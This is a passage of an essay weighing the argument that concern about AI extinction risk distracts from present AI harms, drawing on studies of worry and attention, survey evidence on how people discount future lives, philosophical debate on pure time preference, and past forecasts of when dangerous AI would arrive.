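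They put a dilemma to the statement's signatories. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those who ran AI companies should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance nobody could predict, they should give more weight to the harms AI was already causing.

The dilemma leaves out a third position, that a danger can be decades off and still need work now because the remedy is slow, as with Russell's asteroid. Still, perhaps the wall can wait, unlike the patient who needs an operation this week.

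Lazar and colleagues made a better argument when they asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the AI it already has. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones. If such institutions are possible, money spent on present harms also lowers the distant risk, so C is larger than it first appears.

An editorial in *Nature* that June was blunter. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its headline as "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about extinction "fearmongering" and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand that helps technology firms avoid regulation. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru similarly regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people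 who have invested heavily in AI companies. This philosophical analysis calls such claims the "Distraction Argument".

She may be right about some of them. But if the engineer who warns about the dam turns out to own a cement works, that doesn't change how many lives the wall would save. It gives the council a reason to ask a second engineer, but no evidence about whether the money would do more good if spent on the hospital.

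Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made the most explicit statement about scarce resources in the magazine *Noema*. They pointed out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose. They did not want research on extinction from AI to stop, and thought some of it would bring immediate benefits, but they objected to ranking the danger alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They cited asteroid strikes as a precedent, since the world spends relatively little on preventing them because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

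Past low spending on distant hazards is weak evidence that present harms have the better claim, because people may have chosen badly. If a hazard has received little money, the cheapest and most useful work on it may still be undone.

### How low is the bar?

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to set up two Cambridge centres on the risks and future of technology, argued in reply to *Nature* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. He therefore thinks that people who set aside the risk of extinction have a much heavier burden of proof than people who take it seriously, and that *Nature*'s editors had neither the expertise nor the certainty to meet it.

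This is a good answer to people who call a danger speculative and then ignore it, but it only partly answers the argument from opportunity cost. Even an emergency room that takes every chest pain seriously has to choose which patient gets its one free bed.

Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude guide to the highest extinction risk that people should accept. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 lives. A project that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 0.8 lives on average, while the hospital could save 3 with the same money. So a danger can be worth taking seriously even when the next project to reduce it is not worth its cost.

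If the chance is instead 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and a project that removed one ten-millionth of the risk would save an expected 8 lives. A critic who still prefers the hospital must argue that the project would remove even less of the risk, or that the chance is far below 1%. Richards and colleagues argue both, since they think that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that planning for it is impractical because the unknowns multiply the further ahead one looks. For a hazard this large, the opportunity cost argument therefore usually depends mainly on doubts about p and e.

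Those doubts deserve some weight, because nobody can tell a project that removes one ten-millionth of a risk from one that removes nothing. Richards and colleagues also object that supporters of the cause multiply a tiny probability by an infinite loss, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and so can justify anything. But eight billion deaths is a finite loss, so the expected loss still depends on the probability. Price adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, for example, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%.

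### Worry during the pandemic

Critics who call a distant danger a distraction rank it below present ones and also claim that effort on it takes something away from them. At least four things might run short: people's worry, the media's attention, money and skilled labour, and legislators' time. Each needs its own evidence, because a reader may be able to worry about two dangers at once, but an editor can't print two stories in the same space.

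The idea that people have a limited capacity for worry is known as the finite pool of worry. Weber traces it to 1991 work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, and describes a test on Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worries from 0 to 10. In the second scenario, they also received a forecast of a bad season. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of about −0.5).

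This is suggestive, but the farmers may have been reasonable. Their political worries included taxes, and a farmer who expects a poor harvest has less to be taxed on. The correlation could arise because some farms are more exposed to the weather and others to government policy.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test. If people have a fixed amount of worry, a new disease that threatened their lives and jobs should have made them worry less about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth measure was how serious it was for themselves and their families, and the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the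 bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

These questions were mostly about how serious the danger was, which is not the same as worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about worry. As worry about Covid rose, worry about climate change did not fall. An earlier poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used the phrase "worry begets worry" for its finding that when individuals became more worried about Covid, they tended to become more worried about climate change too.

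Other results are mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise across several European countries. It also cites studies in which concern fell during economic recessions, and an experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies. The paper's own survey, from autumn 2023, found that 49% of Ukrainian adults worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, in a country where 52% said the war had completely changed their lives. Nobody had asked the same people before the invasion, so their worry may once have been higher, but the war had clearly not eliminated it.

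### Attention does run short

Attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" were only about 1.5% of the total in those months, too few to explain the drop by making the total bigger. People chose to write about climate change less. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

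Smirnov and Hsieh, in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, also found that people tweeted less about climate change when Covid cases and deaths were higher, and took this as support for a limit on how much people can worry. But tweets are evidence of what people are attending to. Since worry mostly persisted in the surveys while tweeting declined, a limit on attention explains the results better.

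So critics who fear that stories about AI doom push other stories out of the news have some evidence, though it is indirect. In the pandemic, an immediate danger took attention from a slower one, while the critics of 2023 feared the reverse. Covid was also a much bigger event than a few months of headlines about superintelligence, since it closed schools, emptied offices and stopped the marches that had kept climate change in the news.

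### What headlines about extinction do

The direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800 different people.

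Participants in the three main groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

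Participants then rated AI's existential risks, its immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and its benefits. For each outcome, they rated how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of the immediate harms.

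| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. If extinction stories distracted people, the numbers should be negative.

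The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which looks convincing only when taken alone. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four will pass the usual threshold by luck even if there are no real effects. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

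In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms than a catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This probably reflects the limits of the scale rather than a belief that a catastrophe for humanity matters no more than biased software. Someone who has given job losses an 8 can give extinction at most a 10.

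The experiments are a limited test of distraction. None of the three ratings measures worry itself. Participants answered after reading five headlines, so the results can't show what years of coverage would do. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction leaves out another story. An editor choosing between a story about extinction and one about immediate harms would need to compare readers of the two kinds of headlines.

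The main limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's study is that it measured opinions, not budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, takes their result as evidence against a simple theory that talk of distant risks distracts individuals from present ones, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

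### Money, researchers and laws

Money is the clearest example of a resource that can't be used twice, but comparing totals would not show that one cause had taken money from another. If spending on extinction risk doubled while spending on bias stayed the same, the new money might have come from donors who would otherwise have bought malaria nets or spent it on themselves. To show distraction, a critic would need to find funders who moved money from present harms to extinction risk, or who would have paid for work on present harms if they hadn't heard about extinction risk.

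Skilled labour is harder to redirect than money. An engineer who studies how language models deceive people could probably study how they mislead patients, but a lawyer who specialises in discrimination at work can't easily switch to the behaviour of hypothetical machines. Where skills transfer, the same work may serve both causes. Richards and colleagues give the example of research into detecting unintended manipulative behaviour in AI systems, which would be useful now and more useful if the systems became powerful. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price thinks scarce money is a reason for the two camps to work together, since separate groups of specialists may waste it.

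The critics' case is probably strongest on legislative time. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, and a minister who spends a month on one bill has a month less for the rest. Legislators seem to share the concern. A British House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, and noted that there might be no early warning of it.

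But one law can deal with both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some present uses, such as social scoring, and regulates AI in hiring and lending. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the 2025 code of practice says include loss of human control. The Act's drafters still had to divide their time between the two kinds of harm, so either may have received less attention than it would have alone.

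A rule against one harm can also make another worse. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on releasing AI models openly, meant to stop a rogue system from spreading, could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Lazar and colleagues feared that the rules AI companies were asking for would strengthen those companies. If they are right, this objection is stronger than the one about distraction, because the rules would do damage even if legislators had unlimited time.

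Legislators may also pass one law and feel that they have dealt with AI. Weber calls this the single action bias: people who take one step against a danger often feel less worried and take no more. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or have crop insurance, though they may simply have had less need of them. If governments behave in the same way, it matters a good deal which harm the first law deals with, and a law that covers both present and distant harms is safer than one that covers either alone.

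### When the money never reaches the hospital

The council turns down the second stretch of wall, which would have saved 2.5 lives, because the hospital could save 3 with the same money. That decision is right if the hospital gets the money. But if the council spends it on a car park, the hospital was never the real alternative, and the council should have built the wall, because the car park would save almost no lives (C is close to zero).

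The council may not know where the money will end up. If it reaches the hospital with probability q and otherwise saves nobody, then C is 3q, and the wall is the better choice unless q is above about 83%. Somebody who controls the whole budget can be that confident, but a councillor who votes against the wall and hopes that a different committee will fund the hospital probably can't.

The argument that present harms have the better claim is a good reason for caring less about a distant hazard when someone has compared the two, can move resources from the hazard to the present harm, and does so. A foundation that closes its programme on AI catastrophe and hires the same number of people to study biased medical software meets these conditions, if it has reason to think they will do more good there. An AI company that closes its catastrophic-risk team because "the real harms are happening now",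 but spends the salaries on advertising, is only using present harms as an excuse. People who neglect present harms because extinction would be worse should also be able to show where their effort goes.

Ordinary citizens are harder to judge, because most of them control very little money and no legislative time. A voter who does nothing about AI may still be right that the government should deal with job losses first. But he has little reason to save his worry for jobs, since evidence from the pandemic and from the Zurich experiments suggests that he could worry about extinction without worrying less about jobs.

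The most common reason people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the statement on extinction was that other priorities mattered more. Rethink Priorities did not ask them which priority should get the next sum of money, or how much good the money would do there. Someone who had compared these priorities could answer both questions, at least roughly.

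## Whether people value later lives less, and whether they may

Suppose the man below the dam trusts the engineer's forecast, expects no later council to do the work better, and knows that the hospital has all the money it can use. If he still cares less about a flood in twenty years than about one next year, the only remaining reason is the date, and he has a pure time preference. Official guidance on public spending tends to assume that the public has this preference, and most philosophers who have written about it think that nobody should. But it is hard to show that people have it about other people's lives, because survey questions seldom rule out their other reasons for caring less.

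### A hundred lives now or thousands later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In one version, interviewers said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years unless the government controlled it. There was only enough money for one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. According to Resources for the Future, the research institute where Cropper and Portney worked, 68% chose A. The interviewers then asked again, raising the number of lives B would save for people who had chosen A and lowering it for the rest. Other households considered delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

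From the answers, the researchers estimated how many later lives the median respondent counted as equal to one life today:

| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| 50 years | 11 | 5% |
| 100 years | about 45 | 4% |

Many people discounted later lives much more than the median respondent did. For example, 38% would rather save 100 people today than 4,000 in 25 years, and 47% would rather save 100 today than 7,000 in a century. About one in ten chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

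These figures are weaker evidence of pure time preference than they look, because the question doesn't rule out most of the other reasons for discounting. The interviewers said that programme B would save 200 lives, but respondents may not have believed them. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that doctors will be able to cure the disease by then anyway, and an independent 60% chance that the government will drop the programme. He expects B to save only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the lives it promises. He therefore wants about six later lives for each life today, as the median respondent did, even though he has no time preference.

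The way the numbers grow with the delay also doesn't show whether impatience or doubt explains people's answers, because both can produce the same ones. If there is on average a 20% chance each year that something will cancel the benefit, the curve Sozou derived for uncertain promises gives 2, 3, 6, 11 and 21 lives for the five delays. The first four are very close to what people said. This doesn't prove that respondents were thinking about uncertainty, since other explanations produce similar curves and the surveys covered different places.

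Cropper and colleagues also asked people who had chosen the present programme both times to explain why. The table gives their main reasons.

| Reason for always saving lives now | Delays of 5 and 10 years | Delays of 25 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress will save people in the future | 23% | 31% |
| People should live day by day | 21% | 32% |
| The future is uncertain | 11% | 15% |
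| The life saved may be the respondent's own, or a relative's | 7% | 7% |
| Saving lives now means more lives later | 5% | 3% |

Only "live day by day" sounds like pure time preference, and even that is unclear, because the researchers grouped it with the wish to solve today's problems, which could be a view about urgency. People who say the future is uncertain are talking about probability. People who think saving a life now leads to more lives later, because the survivors will have children, may care a great deal about the future.

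Cropper and colleagues wanted to know how people value lives apart from what it costs to save them, so they suspected that respondents who cited technological progress had answered a different question. Resources for the Future suggests that these respondents may have felt that future generations should look after themselves, which is a moral claim about who should pay, or may not have believed that anyone's life in 25 years depended on programme B, which rejects the question's premise. They could hold either view without thinking that a later death matters less.

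Self-interest may explain some of the rest. Older people discounted later lives more heavily, as did people with children at home when the delay was 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents would rather protect their children while they are young. But the 40% of respondents in the national survey who said they had thought about the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely than others to choose the programme that would save lives now.

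### How the question changes the answer

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked 401 people to compare present and later lives, using several versions of the question, and got widely varying results. Many versions showed no preference for the present generation. If people had a settled preference about later lives, the different versions should have revealed roughly the same one. Frederick concluded that each way of asking brings some considerations to mind, such as uncertainty, and suppresses others.

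*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) describes some of the questions Frederick asked. In one, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. In another, 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in their own. But when asked how many lives a programme must save a century from now to match 100 lives this year, respondents gave a median answer of 324. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, though the second plan saves ten more lives.

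Lloyd defends time preference and thinks these results favour his side on balance. Someone can believe that two deaths are equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. The choice between 300 lives now and an even split also involves fairness between generations, so it may show only that fairness mattered more to people than the date did. Lloyd's reading of the direction of the results is reasonable, but the preference is much weaker than the one Cropper and colleagues found. Over a hundred years, an answer of 324 implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, compared with nearly 4% in the earlier survey.

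The choice between 150 and 160 lives supports the same conclusion. 46% of Frederick's respondents didn't choose the smaller total, though someone who cared only about the number of lives and their dates would have chosen it if he discounted at more than about 0.8% a year. In Maryland, only about a third of people chose 200 lives in 25 years over 100 now, although anyone who discounted at less than 2.8% should have done so. The difference may come from the samples or the wording. Lloyd reports that Frederick suspected the wording of some questions, because asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more later hints that later lives should count for less.

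Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, asked similar questions of nearly 10,000 British adults, in face-to-face interviews between 2013 and 2015. The first question offered three health policies with the same cost, each of which would save six million lives:

| Policy | Own generation | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation | Share who chose it |
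|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 13% |
| B | None | 3 million | 3 million | 26% |
| C | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 54% |

The researchers worried that people had chosen C only because equal shares look fair. They changed C so that it saved one, two and three million lives in the three generations, and asked a new sample. The share choosing A rose to 23%, but 51% still chose C. When the policies prevented disastrous floods instead of deaths, 29% of people in the first version and 32% in the second chose the policy that did most for their own generation.

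The totals were equal, so anyone who gave later lives even slightly less weight, and cared about nothing else, should have chosen A. Most people did not choose A, including most of those who had never had children. Graham and colleagues point out that A would also have ranked first under the British Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5%.

But the question was partly about who would benefit, as well as when. Each policy would start the following year and run for thirty years, so it might save a father and his daughter in the same week. Respondents who wanted to put the young first would have avoided A whatever they thought about the future, and many people do want this. In the American surveys, the median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. The quarter of British respondents who chose B, which would save nobody in their own generation,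 probably had a reason like this, since someone who counted every life equally would have had no reason to prefer it.

### Strangers and grandchildren

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that phrases such as "your children's generation" may have brought family ties into the answers. People may favour those they feel close to, whenever those people live, which could explain both the American and the British results. The later lives in the American surveys belonged to strangers, while the British survey described later people as the contemporaries of respondents' own children and grandchildren. Researchers could separate closeness in time from closeness of relationship by asking people whether they would rather save a stranger this year or their own grandchild in forty years, and most grandparents would presumably choose the grandchild.

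Ordinary impatience also seems a poor model for choices about future generations. Someone who wants a holiday now dislikes waiting for it, but nobody who answered the American surveys expected to live through the century before programme B saved anyone. The evidence on whether impatience is connected to these choices is mixed. Cropper and colleagues found that people who always took $10,000 at once over a larger sum later also discounted future lives more heavily. Lloyd cites a study by Jacobs and Matthews in which people more impatient about their own rewards discounted the benefits of public policies less, and another by Bechtel and colleagues that found no connection between private impatience and support for policies with later benefits.

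If people do favour those socially close to them, that is easier to defend than favouring people because they live sooner, since most of us think parents may put their own children first. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* discusses an argument by Andreas Mogensen that extends this to whole generations. The people alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation, who are their children, than about remote descendants. Mogensen accepts that the relevant distance is "in the family tree", not in time. His argument therefore gives almost no reason to neglect a flood in twenty years, which would kill today's children as adults and many of their parents.

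### The case against counting the date

Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, wrote that philosophers are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" pure time preference as a guide for society. Lloyd quotes the remark and lists many of the philosophers, among them Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, and Derek Parfit, who wrote a 1992 paper on the subject with Tyler Cowen. (This is the same Cowen who recommends agnosticism about AI, so a person can reject time preference and still doubt forecasts of disaster.)

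The usual argument against discounting later deaths appeals to impartiality. A government should not give a death less weight because of the victim's race or sex, since neither affects how bad it is to die. The year of the death seems just as irrelevant. If the engineer's two floods would kill equally many people with equally good lives ahead of them, critics ask why the later victims' deaths should matter less. They often add that few people would discount a death because it happened a thousand miles away.

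Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and, like Pigou, blamed a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that he took a different tone elsewhere. He wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the end of life was so far off that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". He may have been describing his own feelings rather than recommending a policy, but the two passages show that a person can be unmoved by a distant event and still think it wrong to discount it.

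*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) discusses a further objection from the philosopher John Broome. People who lived shortly before Julius Caesar's wars and discounted the future at a steady rate would have judged the two World Wars less bad than Caesar's, because the World Wars were so far in the future. We judge the World Wars far worse. The disagreement would remain even if the earlier people knew exactly how many would die in each war, and Broome finds it absurd that the ranking should depend on when someone makes it.

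Mintz-Woo replies that the earlier people could only guess what would happen in the twentieth century and whether anything they did would affect it, while we know that the wars happened. This is a good defense of discounting for uncertainty, but not of discounting deaths that are certain. It is also compatible with much of the philosophical tradition, since Mintz-Woo notes that even Sidgwick allowed people to give the future less weight when they were unsure of their effects on it.

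Mintz-Woo's own discount rate reflects only the chance that a policy will make no difference to later people. For climate policy, he puts the chance that something else makes humanity extinct first at 0.1% a year, a figure he takes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. He guesses 0.01% a year for the chance that people have left the Earth, and the same for the chance that they are living in some way that protects them from the climate, such as under domes. The total is 0.12% a year. At that rate, a death in twenty years has about 98% of the weight of a death today.

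Parfit thought that people who use such a rate misdescribe their own moral view, because they say that remote harms are less important when they mean that remote harms are less likely. Mintz-Woo regards the rate as a convenient way to do the calculation. It lets an analyst compare policies without putting a value on human extinction, because an outcome that is the same under every policy doesn't affect the comparison. For the same reason, an analyst couldn't apply the full rate to a project meant to prevent extinction. The benefits of a policy to stop AI from killing everyone can't be discounted by the chance that AI will kill everyone, since the policy is meant to change that chance.

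### Two missiles

Lloyd defends time preference itself. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a different town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked say she should save the 5,000, and he concludes that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save lives.

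He doubts that a weak imagination explains their answer. A person's own old age may be hard to picture, but 5,000 strangers this week are not obviously easier to picture than 6,000 strangers later, especially if the two towns are almost identical. The experiments on construal give some reason to question this, because they suggest that people picture more distant things in less detail. People may also have trouble accepting that everything else is equal. In seventy years, the second town might move, or somebody might break into the bunker and disarm the missile. If they think the chance of something like that is more than one in six, they should save the 5,000 even if they have no time preference.

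Lloyd also offers a reason why the date might matter. People owe more to those they have certain relationships with, such as friends and fellow citizens, and he thinks that living at nearly the same time is such a relationship. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town can both affect almost everything that will happen over the next seventy years. The residents of the second town will be able to affect only what happens after the second missile is due. The woman therefore shares possible responsibilities with the first town that she doesn't share with the second.

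Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing responsibilities has this effect. They imagine a divorced man whose former wife and daughter are trapped in a burning building. As a parent, he shares more responsibilities with his former wife than with his daughter, but he should clearly save his daughter. Lloyd avoids this result by counting everything that the laws of physics allow two people to affect, rather than the duties they actually have. Beard and Kaczmarek then ask why a merely possible responsibility should bring people closer together. That objection seems right, since Lloyd's view would make the woman owe more to the first town because of events that neither she nor its people will ever try to influence.

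Even if Lloyd is right about the relationship, his view gives little support to people who ignore distant disasters. Under a constant discount rate, one life today would outweigh a billion lives at some remote date, which he finds extremely implausible. He argues that everyone also has a general duty to save lives, which does not depend on any relationship. The weight of later lives can therefore fall with distance in time, but it must stay above some minimum. If the minimum were half that of a present life, a billion future deaths would count for at least as much as 500 million deaths today, however far off they were. Lloyd does not say how high the minimum should be.

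The minimum can make preferences reverse over time. Suppose the weight starts at 1, falls by less each year, and levels off at a half. If the two missiles were due in 200 and 270 years, both towns would have a weight of about a half, so it would be better to save the 6,000. Just under 200 years later, the first town would be days from destruction and its weight would be back near 1, so it would be better to save the 5,000. Critics treat this kind of reversal as a mark of irrationality. Lloyd accepts it, and thinks that a person's strongest duty can change as time passes.

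### Help that goes only one way

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer a defence based on the fact that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. They imagine an accident that injures miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. They think a miner in A who can help only one person should favour someone in A, because miners in B can also help the injured there. Similarly, people living in 2100 could receive help from us and from each other, while people living today can receive help only from us. If everyone cared equally about all the people they could help, those in 2100 would receive more care in total.

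This is a fair reason to leave some work to later people, but the formula for the value of acting now already includes it. The help that later people will give each other lowers e, so lowering D as well would count that help twice. Beard and Kaczmarek admit they have no answer yet for cases where we are confident that future people will not help. Extinction is the extreme case. If everyone in shaft B will die unless somebody in A acts, the miner in A can't count on the people in B to rescue each other.

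They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worried about how much the present would owe the future if nobody had a time preference. If every pound that one generation invests pays a small return for ever, endless later generations gain from that generation's one loss, so almost any sacrifice would be worth making. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". But we can limit how much people have to give up without counting later deaths for less. Most of us think that nobody has to give everything he owns to save strangers today, and we don't infer that a stranger's death matters less than other deaths. Reinforcing a wall is also a much smaller sacrifice than the one that worried Arrow.

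### What growth can and cannot discount

People sometimes borrow a discount rate from economics and apply it to deaths. The usual formula, known as the Ramsey rule, comes from Ramsey's work on how much a country should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, the goods and services people use. The pure time preference is δ, the growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

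Suppose δ is 0.5%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%. Then r is 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5% a year. Of those 3.5 points, 3 come from expected growth and have nothing to do with impatience. If people in 2060 will be much richer than we are, a pound will do more good now than then, even if we care about both generations equally. The council can therefore reasonably discount the cost of replacing carpets after a distant flood at about 3.5%.

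An analyst should not discount deaths at the same rate as money. The growth term, ηg, measures how much less a little extra money is worth to richer people, but someone who drowns in 2060 loses no less of his life because he was richer. With extinction, the assumption that people will be richer in the future also fails, because there will be no people afterwards. That leaves only δ, plus any allowance the analyst has made for the chance that the policy makes no difference.

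Survivors of a catastrophe may be poorer than we are, which would make g negative. If consumption fell by 2% a year, the discount rate in the example would be 0.5 − 3 = −2.5%, and a pound's worth of help in twenty years would count for about £1.66 today. Beard and Kaczmarek criticise Stern and William Nordhaus for assuming, in their dispute over climate change, that the economy would keep growing whatever governments did. On that assumption, climate policy is a choice between more growth soon and more growth later, which is a poor description of a danger that could end growth.

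People who still want to put later generations last because they will be richer should apply the same reasoning to rich and poor people today. Nordhaus described η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. Stern and Taylor replied that with an η of 3, a figure from one of his examples, it would be worth taking money from a rich person to give to someone with a fifth as much, even if 99% of it were lost in the transfer. This is because each pound would do the poorer person 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as much good. Few people who discount the future at such rates support redistribution on that scale today.

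### How much difference the rate makes

Even someone who rejects all these arguments and adopts a pure time preference has to choose a rate. The table shows how much a death at various times in the future would count compared with a death today.

| Discount rate per year | 20 years | 100 years | 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.0000003 |
| 3% | 0.55 | 0.05 | practically zero |

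Over many centuries, even a small discount rate removes almost all the weight given to later lives. At 1% a year, a million people living 1,500 years from now count for about a third of one person today. Time preference therefore matters greatly to philosophers who base the case against extinction on the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. If population and wellbeing stayed constant, a 1% rate would make humanity's whole future, however long, worth only about as much as the next hundred years would be worth without discounting.

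Beard and Kaczmarek argue that time preference weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly. This understates the effect if the case depends on trillions of people in the far future, because discounting removes most of their weight. But they are right that the remaining loss is still immense, since it includes everyone alive at the time, and even at a 3% annual discount rate the future is worth about 33 undiscounted years of everybody's life. They also consider the view that only people who already exist matter. On that view, the discount rate should be the rate at which those people die of other causes, about 0.8% a year, so roughly 85% of the weight would remain after twenty years.

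Over a few decades, time preference can still change a close decision, as it did when the man below the dam discounted deaths at 3.5% a year. But if the flood would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, reinforcing the wall would count for about 28 lives at a rate of 3%, compared with three for the hospital. The council would have to discount deaths at about 15% a year for the date alone to make the hospital the better choice.

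The median respondent in the American surveys gave a life in 25 years about a sixth of the weight of a life today. Even if all of that discounting were pure time preference, he should still want the larger flood prevented. The 38% who would rather save 100 people today than 4,000 in 25 years should not, because they gave the later lives less than a fortieth of the weight. But about a third of the people who explained such choices said that technological progress would make it easier to save lives later, and they would have to reconsider if they learned that it would not.

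## How the case for waiting on AI has fared since 2015

Like the Americans who expected technology to save the later lives, people who advise waiting on AI are making a forecast. They expect dangerous AI to be a long way off, and warnings and remedies to come first. Nobody could check this forecast in 2015, but by late 2026 there was a decade of evidence.

### The dates people gave

Ng, Hanson and Yann LeCun are three of the best-known people to say that dealing with the danger from AI could wait. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI and ran research at Facebook, later Meta. The table lists how far off each of them thought the danger was.

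| Who and when | How far off | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015 | Maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands | AI that turns evil |
| Ng, 2017 | Hundreds or thousands of years, if ever | AI that becomes sentient |
| LeCun, 2017 | Decades | Machines as intelligent as people |
| LeCun, 2023 | Years, if not decades | AI that overtakes human intelligence |
| LeCun, February 2026 | Years | AGI |
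| Hanson, 2019 | At least a century, perhaps several | Human-level AI |
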